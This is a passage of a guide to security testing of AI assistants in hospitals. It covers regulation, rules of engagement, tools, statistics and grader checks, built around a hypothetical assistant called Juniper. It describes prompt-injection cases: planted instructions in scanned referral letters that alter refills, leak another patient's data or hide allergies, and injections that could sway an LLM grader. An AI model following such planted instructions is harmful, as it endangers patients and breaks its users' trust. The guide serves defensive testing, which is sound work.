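The vendor can promise only what its own suppliers allow. A hospital should ask whether the vendor's contract with the model provider includes terms that support the vendor's promises to the hospital, especially on notice of changes. If the provider can replace the model without warning, a vendor's promise to report changes once it learns of them gives the hospital little protection.

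The original test report is more useful than the summary most vendors offer. A finding of "no critical issues" in the summary may come from a test that covered the web pages around the assistant but excluded the model. A reader can check this in a few minutes from the scope and methods in the original report. A vendor may reasonably hold back details that would help an attacker, but the hospital can then read the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

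Hospitals can draw on existing guides in these negotiations instead of writing everything from scratch. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published guides for this in April and June 2026. The FDA also points to an older joint security plan from the council as a model for the security documents that manufacturers give customers. Following these guides is voluntary, so the hospital needs to copy the terms it wants into the signed contract.

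### Which features fall outside the device rules

Many of the generative AI features in hospitals today are probably not medical devices under US law. The statute excludes software for administrative work, such as billing, and most software that only stores or displays patient records. It also excludes software that gives recommendations to clinicians, if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Medical coding tools, prior-authorisation tools and ordinary AI scribes will usually fall outside the device rules.

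Patient chatbots are harder to classify. One that gives out appointment times is administrative, but the exclusion for recommendations covers advice to health professionals, so a chatbot that tells patients how to treat themselves doesn't qualify. Juniper's chart summaries and its copying of existing prescriptions into refills look clerical. Proposing a new dose would be closer to a device function, and the classification might depend on whether the clinician can see where the dose came from. The manufacturer's stated purpose matters a lot, so a clinic should get the vendor's position in writing.

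These legal categories describe the vendor's intended use, which an attacker can ignore. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance warns that someone could hack a non-device function so that it performs a device function and harms patients. A planted letter that makes a chart summariser recommend a dose would fit that description. Testers should therefore choose their tests from the threat table, whatever the product's legal status.

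### What the FDA recommends and what the law requires

The FDA issued the current version of *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* on 3 February 2026. Its recommendations are non-binding and cover devices, including those that don't need an application before sale. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revision as "Level 2" guidance, which the agency uses for minor policy changes and technical clarifications. The update aligned the document with new quality rules, so manufacturers probably don't need to replace a testing programme based on the previous version.

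The guidance recommends that manufacturers consider four types of testing:

- **Security requirements:** evidence that the manufacturer built in each requirement, and reasons for where it drew the system's boundary
- **Threat mitigation:** evidence that each protection works against the threats in the diagrams
- **Vulnerability testing:** misuse cases, malformed inputs, combinations of weaknesses, scans for known faults and analysis of the code, including a search for built-in passwords
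- **Penetration testing:** attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in the product

After release, manufacturers should repeat security testing at intervals that match the risk, such as once a year. They should also state how independent the testers were from the developers, and may need to hire an outside firm to ensure enough independence.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act creates a separate, binding duty for anyone who submits one of the main types of marketing application for a "cyber device". A cyber device includes software validated, installed or authorised by the applicant, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads the internet condition broadly enough to include a device with a USB port. Almost any medical device that uses a cloud-hosted LLM would meet that condition.

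Section 524B requires the applicant to submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. The applicant must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and must release patches on a justified regular cycle, or as soon as possible if a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risk. It must also provide an inventory of software components. These duties don't mention penetration testing, but an applicant would struggle to show reasonable assurance without it.

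One part of the guidance fits LLMs badly. The FDA considers a change to an algorithm generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and so asks for less paperwork, if the architecture, software structure and connectivity stay the same. That makes sense for most devices, but replacing Juniper's model with a newer one could fit that description, and the new model might follow planted instructions far more or less often. A buyer should want a retest after such a change, even if the FDA would not expect a full security file.

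The FDA's draft guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), also lists seven risks that attackers could cause or worsen: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain why their testing suits the model's risks, and the testing should include at least fuzzing (testing with malformed inputs) and penetration testing. The FDA's page still marked the document as a draft in July 2026, and the agency appears not to have issued a final version by December.

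The draft's cybersecurity section doesn't mention prompt injection. The closest item is model evasion, in which an attacker modifies an input to trick the model into an "incorrect classification". That wording suits software that labels a scan as normal or abnormal. A prompt injection can make Juniper call a tool or reveal a record, and neither is a classification. One suggested defence against evasion is a strict check that inputs match expected patterns. This works for an image of known size and format, but a referral letter can contain almost any text. A manufacturer could therefore address all seven items and still miss the main weakness of an LLM product. A buyer who reads "tested in line with FDA guidance" should ask specifically about prompt injection.

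The August 2026 discussion paper comes closer to covering products like Juniper. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to third-party models, and seeks views on agents that take several steps on their own and use external tools. Lenz describes a proposed risk scale with two axes. The first is what the software does, from giving information that directs no action, through recommending actions and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully on its own. The second is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Queuing a refill for signature would be somewhere around supervised action, and the harm from an error would depend heavily on the drug.

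The paper creates no legal duties. FDA's page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose a policy change. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The paper's two axes may help a vendor sort its functions, but the vendor can't claim to comply with them.

### HIPAA duties now and in prospect

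HIPAA applies to most US hospitals and clinics, and to vendors that handle patient data for them, whether or not the product is a device. Its Security Rule already requires a risk analysis, which is an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic PHI. Integrity is easy to overlook, but the rule also covers attacks that change a medication list without leaking anything. A clinic that adds Juniper should therefore include both leaks and tampering in its analysis, and can draw much of it from the map and threat table.

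The current rule also calls for periodic technical evaluation, but it doesn't prescribe a penetration test. The US Department of Health and Human Services proposed to change this in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). Under the proposal, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *OCR Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Modernize the HIPAA Security Rule*, organisations would have to run a penetration test at least every 12 months and a vulnerability scan at least every six. Each year, they would also need vendors that handle patient data to verify in writing that the required technical safeguards are in place.

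These proposed changes are not yet law. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions. HHS says the existing rule remains in effect, so a vendor that says HIPAA requires a yearly penetration test is wrong as of December 2026. Projected dates often slip, and the final text may differ from the proposal. A clinic that wants a yearly test can still require one in its contract.

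The proposal discusses AI, and Physicians Practice's *Key Components of the HHS Security Rule NPRM* highlights two concerns, the mining of sensitive data and criminals' use of AI for more sophisticated attacks. It recommends covering AI in the annual risk analysis. This is sound advice, but a clinic that covered only those two concerns would miss the risk of instructions planted in its own AI assistant.

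HHS finished a different HIPAA rule in November 2026, which is likely to cause some confusion. *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that some people have called it a security update, but it amends the Privacy Rule and does not change the Security Rule. Its main effect is to give patients faster access to their records.

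The new rule gives hospitals a reason to reopen vendor contracts. A vendor that handles patient data needs a business associate agreement, the contract in which it accepts HIPAA duties. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026) says organisations must amend these agreements by 18 January 2028 at the latest. It adds that they could perhaps include the Security Rule changes in the same round if HHS publishes them on time, but calls this speculative. It also advises against unnecessary amendments between January and July 2027, since an organisation that changes an agreement then can lose the longer deadline. A clinic that wants testing rights sooner could put them in its main service contract.

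### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Like the FDA's draft, the article doesn't mention prompt injection, but its wording about altering a system's use or output is broad enough to include it.

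An amending law delayed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. A drafting tool with no medical purpose may not be high-risk. A European hospital buying a feature now will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so it can ask the vendor for a compliance date.

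### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement are the written terms the testers work under. They should start with permission from every organisation whose systems the test touches. A clinic can permit tests of its own accounts and settings, but it can't give permission on behalf of the vendor, the cloud host or the model provider. Testing without permission can break computer misuse laws as well as contracts.

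People often forget to get the model provider's permission. Providers' terms often restrict attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and their automated monitoring can suspend an account that appears to be attacking the model. If the test shares an account with the live product, clinicians could lose Juniper in the middle of a clinic. The testers should get the provider's written consent, or confirm that its published policy allows the work, and use a separate account. If the provider refuses, they can still test the permission checks and tool code by sending bad requests to those components without involving the model.

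All test patients should be synthetic. Using real charts would expose them to the testers and possibly to the model provider, and every transcript would become another copy to protect. The synthetic charts should be realistic, with years of notes, poor scans, duplicated medication lists and contradictory doses. At least two should be canary records that the test accounts are not authorized to open. Their names and identifiers should be obviously fake to clinic staff, so that nobody mistakes them for real patients.

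The testers work in a separate environment with no route to a real pharmacy, patient or insurer. Before the first attack, someone should check this by sending a harmless refill request and seeing where it stops, because a test environment may still share an email server or order interface with the live system.

The rules should also say when to stop. For Juniper, the testers stop at once and telephone a named person if:

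- any real patient's data appears
- a test order or message leaves the environment
- staff report strange or slow behaviour in the live system
- they find signs that someone else has already broken in

If real data appears, the testers record only enough to locate the fault and tell the clinic's privacy officer, who must decide whether the exposure is a reportable breach. The rules also set a date for deleting transcripts and screenshots.

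The plan needs clinical contacts as well as technical ones. A pharmacist can tell the testers which drugs could kill a patient at double the dose and which would be harmless, since the testers and developers may not know. Clinicians can say which parts of a summary they read before signing. At least one clinical contact should be on call during testing, with the authority to cancel any order that escapes the test environment.

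### How a test environment can mislead

The separate environment protects patients, but it will differ from the live system in ways that can push results up or down. Retrieval is a good example. An injection through a referral letter works only if the software retrieves the letter and the model then follows it:

attack success rate = share of runs that retrieve the letter × share of those runs in which the model follows it

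Suppose Juniper gives the model the ten passages closest to the question. If the test chart has only eight passages, the model will always receive the planted letter. If it follows the letter's instruction 30% of the time, the attack will succeed in 30% of test runs. In a live chart with thousands of passages, retrieval might select the letter one time in ten, and the success rate would be 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. The test therefore overstates the risk unless the attacker writes the letter to match the questions clinicians usually ask, which could bring the rate back towards 30%.

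Other differences hide faults. If the test account can open every synthetic chart, no answer can reveal a record the account isn't allowed to see, so the product will pass the cross-patient test even if its code is faulty. Testers who paste a letter in as text skip the scanner and the text-recognition software, so they don't learn whether faint or tiny print on the page reaches the model. A vendor may also run stricter filters in its demonstration environment than in a live clinic, where filters that block talk of overdoses or self-harm would interfere with care.

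Dummy tools can make a test overstate or understate the danger of an attack. An attack will look more dangerous than it is if the dummy order queue accepts anything while the real one rejects doses above a limit. It will look safer than it is if the dummy queue rejects malformed orders that the real one would try to repair.

Before testing, the vendor and the clinic should compare the two environments on model version, system prompt, filters, retrieval settings, account permissions, tools, and document size and type. The testers should correct the differences they can and report the rest next to the results those differences affect. They should also run the same small set of attacks on the first and last days of testing. If the success rate shifts noticeably, someone may have changed the model or a filter during the test.

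A few checks are worth repeating on the live system after the main test, under tighter rules, because the live permission settings protect real charts and a copy made three months earlier may no longer match them. For example, the testers might confirm that a low-privilege account still can't open a canary record, while a clinical contact watches and the refill tool is switched off for synthetic patients.

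## Choosing test methods and measuring results

No single method covers every threat in Juniper's table. An engineer reading the tool code might discover within an hour that the refill tool accepts any patient identifier, but would need to run repeated attacks to measure how often the model follows instructions in a planted letter. Those attacks might never reach the faulty tool. A good test therefore combines methods, starting with those that give definite answers, and repeats each attack often enough to estimate reliably how often it succeeds.

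### What each method finds, misses and costs

| Method | Good at finding | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and code review | Excessive permissions, tools that don't check their inputs | How often the model follows an attack | Engineers' days, access to the vendor's code |
| Automated scanner | Known attack wordings that still work | Indirect routes nobody has connected, clinical harm | Set-up time and model fees |
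| Manual penetration test | Several small faults that combine into a serious one | Rare outcomes that need hundreds of repeats | Specialists' days or weeks |
| Red teaming with clinicians | Plausible answers that could hurt a patient | Technical break-ins | Clinicians' hours |
| Fixed benchmark | Changes between versions of a product | New attacks | Low once someone has built it |
| Model-driven attacker | Attacks adapted to the product's own replies | Faults outside the attacks it is allowed to try | Low fees, but careful checking |

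Two studies indicate how much time and money testing can take. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 46 people each spent about two hours looking for harmful answers, or roughly 92 person-hours, excluding the organisers' preparation and analysis. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used models to attack other models. They report total fees of $33 to $42 for their four sets of tests, apparently per model tested. That figure excludes the time their physicians spent checking.

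Vendors often offer benchmark scores as evidence of security. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Red teaming*, separates evals, which measure whether a system behaves as intended, from red teaming, which examines how it behaves under hostile or unexpected inputs. It advises using both. A high score for summarising charts is an eval result, so a buyer should also ask for red teaming results.

### An order for the work

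For a product like Juniper, a reasonable order is:

1. Review the design, permissions and tool code.
2. Run an ordinary penetration test of the accounts and APIs, with an automated scan of the model alongside it.
3. Attack the highest-ranked rows of the threat table by hand.
4. Have clinicians use the product and look for dangerous answers.
5. Point a model-driven attacker at the routes that have held up so far.
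6. Save every attack that worked as a fixed set for later retests.

The review comes first because its findings don't depend on chance. If the refill tool never checks the patient identifier, the fault is present on every run, and the vendor can fix it before testers try hundreds of attacks. The review also shows what a manipulated model could reach, so testers know which attacks would matter.

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, has also moved in this direction. According to the software company Superblocks in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the leaders of OWASP's LLM project now aim to harden the application around the model to limit the damage from a successful attack. They previously put more weight on building a model that no one could fool.

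Clinicians come fourth because their time is scarce and they shouldn't spend it on faults a scanner could find. They still need to help the planner define at the start which outcomes count as harmful.

These steps could reasonably be done in a different order. Testers who have read the code may concentrate on the problems they expect from it, while a tester with no inside knowledge behaves more like an outside attacker. A clinic that can't see the code has to start with permission checks on the installed product. If the budget covered only two steps, I would be tempted to skip the scanner, because permission checks and a few manual attacks through referral letters would test Juniper's worst risks more directly.

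### OWASP's lists and testing guides

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks the main security risks in products built on LLMs. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. The table gives the ten categories in the same order as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, with an example of each for Juniper.

| Category | What it could mean for Juniper |
|---|---|
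| Prompt injection | A referral letter changes a refill |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another patient's canary marker |
| Excessive agency | The refill tool can write to any patient's record |
| Supply chain risks | A supplier ships a compromised component |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone alters the dosing guide |
| Unbounded consumption | A flood of long messages slows Juniper or runs up fees |
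| Misinformation | A summary contains an invented dose |
| Hidden context exposure | An answer reveals the system prompt |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index ignores chart permissions |
| Improper output handling | The screen loads an image address that carries chart data |

The list is useful for finding gaps. If nobody has written a threat for unbounded consumption, the planner should be able to explain why. But its order is a poor guide to which risks matter most at a particular clinic. Improper output handling is last on the list, yet in Juniper it could send a patient's diagnosis to an outside server.

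The ranking has a better basis than it used to because OWASP compared its experts' views with thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition. Superblocks reports that the experts' vote still carried three-quarters of the weight, and that the incident data moved misinformation and unbounded consumption up. However, incident data only covers incidents that somebody noticed and traced to the AI feature, so it might miss a quietly altered summary. Because Juniper can call tools, a clinic should also check OWASP's separate top 10 for agentic applications.

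Neither list explains how to run a test, but OWASP has several overlapping guides that do. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, released in January 2025 (OWASP, 2025), sets out a risk-based method covering the model, prompt injection and connections to other systems. The newer *AI Testing Guide* divides the work into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. OWASP still classes it as an incubator project, which means it is at an early stage.

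A third resource, OWASP's *AI security testing*, has the most useful advice for a buyer. It tells testers to set minimum coverage in advance, including which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many test cases, and then to report every category of threat they left out, because "coverage gaps are findings". A clinic could put that sentence in its contract with the testers. The guide also recommends provoking failures such as tool errors, half-finished tasks and an overfull context window. This should reveal problems like Scout's rare fault, in which a retrieval step failed and the model answered without evidence.

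### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

Testers, vendors and regulators often use the same word for different attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, provides a taxonomy that includes poisoning, evasion, privacy breaches and abuse, and is intended as a common language for later standards and practice guides. A planner can add NIST's term to each row of the threat table to make the clinic's results easier to compare with the vendor's. But the taxonomy doesn't include a test procedure or a pass mark, so a buyer learns very little from the claim "tested against the NIST taxonomy".

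ATLAS, from the US nonprofit MITRE, is closer to a catalogue of what attackers do. It arranges attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal at each stage) and technique (the method used to reach that goal). It also includes defences and case studies. A tester can use it to work out the steps before and after an injection. For Juniper's referral letter, these might include finding out which assistant the clinic uses, getting the letter into a chart and moving data out.

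A test report that cites ATLAS should give the version, because the catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives a total of 84 techniques by November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, and it lists the hospital company HCA Healthcare among the contributors.

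Each technique also has a maturity rating that describes the evidence for it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A small clinic can use the ratings to put off testing some of the more exotic attacks, but ATLAS doesn't account for harm to patients, and a feasible attack that could change doses for hundreds of patients still deserves a test. Cunningham and Dotter also describe scripts for imitating attacks, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. A public release of the scripts was still planned in May 2026.

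### Open testing tools

Garak and PyRIT are open-source tools for automated testing. Garak, which Nvidia maintains, is closer to a conventional scanner. It sends a model batches of attack prompts, called probes, and runs detectors on the answers to look for signs that an attack succeeded. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a Python toolkit for building attacks. It suits testers who want a second model to converse with the target and choose each message based on the previous reply. PyRIT takes longer to get started with than Garak and requires more programming, but it can follow a clinic's own threat table more closely.

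Promptfoo tests whole applications as well as models. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it. They announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company and that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting other companies' models. OpenAI said it would continue the open-source project while building the technology into its own platform for agents.

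OpenAI therefore has an interest in how a popular security test rates its own and its competitors' models. There is no evidence that this has affected any results. Anyone can read the open-source code, and a cautious tester can repeat a sample of attacks with garak or PyRIT. OpenAI also sells a managed red-teaming service to large customers, and its documentation forbids using that service to analyse third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. A clinic would need both that permission and the vendor's consent before using the service on a vendor's code.

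All three tools need some work before they can test a product like Juniper. By default, a scanner usually enters its attacks in a chat box, but Juniper is most exposed to attacks in scanned letters. According to the research firm Sacra, promptfoo accepts custom connections through Python, JavaScript or the web. A tester could write one that places a letter in a synthetic chart, asks Juniper for a summary and then checks the refill queue. Sacra also says that the free version limits the number of red-teaming probes, which matters if each attack must be repeated many times. Testers should also check whether the tool sends prompts and answers to an outside service, and record the exact version, since an update can change the attacks and the scoring.

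### What clinicians found in 2024

Balazadeh and colleagues describe a workshop held on 15 August 2024 at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference. The organisers divided the 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, into 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. The groups could use GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 1.5, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, all now superseded. Clinicians first described their daily work, then each group wrote realistic requests based on that work and reported any answer that could cause harm.

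They reported 32 prompts, nearly half of them about treatment options. Hallucinations and failures to interpret images were the most common problems, with six each, followed by incorrect medical knowledge and anchoring (fixing on a misleading detail), with five each. In one case, a participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. In another, a model had to choose between two patients for a liver transplant but had a severity score for only one. It based its choice on an assumption that the other patient's score was lower.

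A security tester working alone could easily have missed both errors. The answers read well, and spotting the errors required knowing what a scan or a score should look like. Juniper could make a similar mistake by filling in a dose that the referral letter leaves out.

The organisers asked participants to act as well-meaning clinicians, so the workshop did not test deliberate attacks. Its results also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the groups recorded harmful answers without counting the acceptable ones.

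Two to four months later, the organisers reran the prompts on the models where participants had found the problems, on the other models, and on the smaller Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Problems first found on this model that reappeared | Problems first found on other models that also appeared here |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 of 17 | 4 of 14 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 8 of 9 | 16 of 22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 5 | 11 of 21 |
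| Mistral 7B | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 17 of 26 |

Across the first column, 27 of 37 problems reappeared on the same model. The other ten may have disappeared because a company changed its model or because the fault occurs only some of the time. The results record only a yes or no for each prompt, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. If a fault occurs on half of all runs, a single re-run will miss it half the time, and a vendor could mistakenly report it as fixed.

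### What automated attackers found in 2025

Pan and colleagues replaced most of the human effort with models. They tested 15 LLMs for privacy, bias and hallucinations, and 16 for robustness, meaning whether a model still answers correctly when someone alters the question.

The main robustness test used 100 medical exam questions that each model had answered correctly. An attacking model then chose from six permitted kinds of change, such as adding an irrelevant detail, suggesting that colleagues favour a wrong answer or inserting an impossible laboratory value. It could switch or combine changes after each reply, for up to five rounds, and stopped at the first wrong answer. On average, 94% of the originally correct answers became wrong. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

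The 94% figure needs careful reading. The most effective change reversed the question, for example by asking which treatment is *not* appropriate, and Pan and colleagues classify this as unlikely in practice. Some altered questions were also faulty. Two physicians who checked samples judged only 86% of the questions with extra answer options to be valid, compared with at least 96% for the other kinds of change they checked. Each model also had up to five chances to fail. If the rounds were independent and equally difficult, a 43% failure rate per round would produce 94% over five.

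A second test was closer to clinical use. Pan and colleagues rewrote each of 192 open-ended health questions once, using only the three more realistic kinds of change. The attacker picked something the model had done right, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and tried to make the model stop doing it. This worked about 76% of the time on the six best models. A tester who copies this design should also re-run the unaltered questions, since some answers would change even if the question didn't.

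The privacy test used 81 requests that would breach privacy rules if a model fulfilled them, such as asking for a message that gives the wrong person a patient's details. Models complied with 86% of them without any attack. An instruction to follow privacy law reduced this to 67%. The attacker then disguised the requests that had failed, and the average rose to 91%. The most effective disguise was a superficial reminder to keep the information confidential.

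These results are for bare models from mid-2025 or earlier, with no access controls, and newer models may do better. The "leaked" information was already in the request, so the results don't show that anyone could make Juniper open another patient's chart. For a tester, the more lasting lesson is the gap between 67% and 91%, because testing with a fixed set of requests would have produced only the first figure.

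### How many times to repeat an attack

An attack success rate is an estimate, so its accuracy depends on the number of runs. Suppose testers send Juniper a planted letter 60 times and it never queues the wrong refill. If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of all 60 attacks failing is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately this upper limit.

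| Runs with no success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack with a success rate below an upper bound of 5% can still be a serious risk, because attackers can try more than once. If each try has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes 50 independent tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). Testers who make 60 runs against the same product have a 30% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^60), so they could easily miss a weakness that a persistent attacker would probably find.

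If some runs succeed, the report should give an interval as well as the percentage. Three successes in 60 runs is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 14% by Wilson's method, which Pan and colleagues also used. The simpler formula behind most survey margins of error works badly when the success rate is near zero. For no successes in 60 runs, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the tests proved the product safe.

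Before they start, testers should fix the number of runs and define what counts as a successful attack. Otherwise they may stop when the result looks good or keep going until it looks bad. They also need a rule for runs that end in an error message. Leaving these runs out can raise the attack success rate, while counting them as successful defences can hide the fact that the product crashes under attack. Testers should also use the product's live settings. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls how much their answers vary, and a test at zero won't show the range of answers that clinicians get.

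Running every row 300 times would be excessive. A clinic might use 300 runs for an attack that could change a dose and 20 for one that makes Juniper write rudely. One successful attack is enough to confirm a missing permission check in ordinary code.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The 64% figure is based on the assumption that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Two products could both have an average attack success rate of 2%, but in the first, every letter has a 2% chance of working each time Juniper reads it, while in the second, 2% of possible letters always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one randomly picked letter that Juniper reads 50 times has about a 64% chance of success against the first product but 2% against the second. If he sends 50 different letters picked at random, he has about a 64% chance against either.

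Real products are probably somewhere in between. The attacker is also unlikely to pick letters at random, because he can raise his chances by learning from failures or practising on a similar assistant until he finds a wording that works. But staff might notice a series of odd letters and block the sender.

The same problem affects the testers' own arithmetic. Sixty runs might mean 12 different letters with five runs each. If runs of the same letter tend to agree, the test contains less information than 60 independent runs. Statisticians estimate the effective number as

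effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number per letter and *r* measures how closely runs of the same letter agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). With *r* at 0.8, the 60 runs are worth about 14, and a clean result gives an upper bound of about 19% instead of 5%. Testers can't calculate *r* from a row with no successes, but they can borrow a rough value from attacks that sometimes work. If runs of the same letter usually agree, writing more letters is a better use of the budget than repeating the old ones.

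Even with many letters, the interval describes only attacks like those in the test set. A vendor can block 500 known letters, with a filter or by training the model on them, and leave the model vulnerable to a new one. This may happen without any intention to cheat, since developers naturally fix the examples they have. A model-driven attacker makes this harder to do but doesn't rule it out. Pan and colleagues limited their robustness attacker to six kinds of change, and they acknowledge that developers could tune models to resist those six.

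A fixed test set is still the right way to check whether an update has brought back an old fault, because only the product changes between runs. To support a claim that Juniper resists attack, testers need an attacker, either a person or a model, that sees Juniper's replies and keeps adapting its approach. Their report should state how many tries the attacker had and what it knew about the product. A buyer can learn far more from "No success after two days with full knowledge of the system prompt" than from a pass rate on an unnamed test set.

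### Checking the grader

Testers need a way to decide whether each run succeeded. For Juniper, ordinary software can often do this by comparing the queued dose with the correct one or searching a reply for a canary marker. These checks take few resources, and testers should use them wherever they can. Judging whether a summary leaves out something important, or whether a reply gives dangerous advice, requires understanding the text. When there are hundreds of answers, testers will usually give that job to another LLM.

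An LLM grader can miss a successful attack or flag a harmless answer. Suppose a grader catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, and the testers run 1,000 attacks before and after the vendor fixes a fault.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 10 |
| Caught by the grader | 90 | 9 |
| Failed attacks wrongly flagged | 45 | about 50 |
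| Reported success rate | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| True success rate | 10% | 1% |

The fix cut the true rate of successful attacks by 90%, but the reported rate fell by only a little more than half. After the fix, most flagged answers are false alarms, and their share grows as successful attacks become rarer.

If the testers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

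For the first column, that is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. Pan and colleagues applied this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to their hallucination results. Their detector caught 83% of hallucinations in a trial set and, judging by the other figures they give, wrongly flagged about 20% of good answers. The raw rates for the 15 models average about 67%, and they report a corrected average of 74%. The correction raised the rate because hallucinations were so common that missed hallucinations outnumbered false alarms. If a product hallucinated on 2% of questions, the same detector would flag about 21% of its answers.

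The graders' error rates have to be measured against human judgments. For the privacy test, two physicians independently reviewed 200 requests and answers without seeing the LLM grader's decisions. They disagreed on four, and the grader matched their agreed verdict on 186, or 93%. For the rewritten health questions, a different grader matched the physicians on 189 of 197.

However, overall agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If 86% of the answers in a sample are breaches, a grader that labels every answer a breach will be right 86% of the time. The clinic should therefore ask for the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately. To estimate both, clinicians need to review enough answers of each kind, including some the grader passed, because any breaches it missed will be among those.

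They should also use answers from the product under test. Pan and colleagues tested their hallucination detector on bad examples from one collection and good examples from another, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart. Juniper's mistakes are likely to be subtler, such as an old dose presented as the current one.

Using a second company's model as a grader can help, but only if clinicians check that grader too. In Pan and colleagues' tests, graders built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models agreed closely on privacy, but the OpenAI-based hallucination detector agreed with the physicians far better than the Anthropic-based one did. A clinic that had chosen the Anthropic-based detector without checking it would have got a different result for the same product.

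The grader is also an LLM, so if Juniper copies an attacker's planted instruction into its summary, that instruction could change the grader's verdict. Testers can include a few known successful attacks of this kind in the clinicians' sample and check whether the grader still flags them.

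## Testing for prompt injection

A test for prompt injection compares two runs of the same request, one with an instruction planted in the text the model reads and one without it. Testers need the clean run to tell whether the instruction caused an error. For example, if Juniper leaves an allergy out of a summary after reading a letter that contains a planted instruction, the instruction may be the cause, or Juniper may leave that allergy out of one summary in twenty anyway.

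Researchers have made this kind of comparison with medical advice and medical images, and their attacks often succeeded, but the models they attacked are now out of date. Developers report far lower attack success rates for models released in 2026. They measured those rates in coding, browsing and other computer tasks, so a clinic still has to test its own product.

### The procedure

The steps are the same for direct injection through a chat and for indirect injection through a message, letter, image, web page or reference document.

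1. Choose a harmful goal from the threat table and define success as something a tester can observe, such as a summary that doesn't mention the patient's penicillin allergy.
2. Plant a harmless marker instruction in the source. It should ask for something no normal answer contains, such as an invented code word at the end of the summary.
3. Run the same request with and without the marker, several times each. Alternate the two versions, so that a model update halfway through affects both equally.
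4. Replace the marker with an instruction aimed at the harmful goal, and repeat the comparison on synthetic patients.
5. Continue each conversation with a follow-up question and a question about safety, then open a new session. Record whether the changed answer persists.
6. Remove the planted text and check that the answers return to normal.

If the code word appears, text from that source can steer the answer. The code word is also safe enough to use in a supervised check on the live system, unlike a harmful instruction. But it doesn't predict how often a real attack will work. A model might add a code word on request and still refuse to hide an allergy. A filter that looks for odd requests may also remove the code word but let through a harmful instruction in ordinary clinical language. Testers who never see the code word should therefore still try a few harmful goals.

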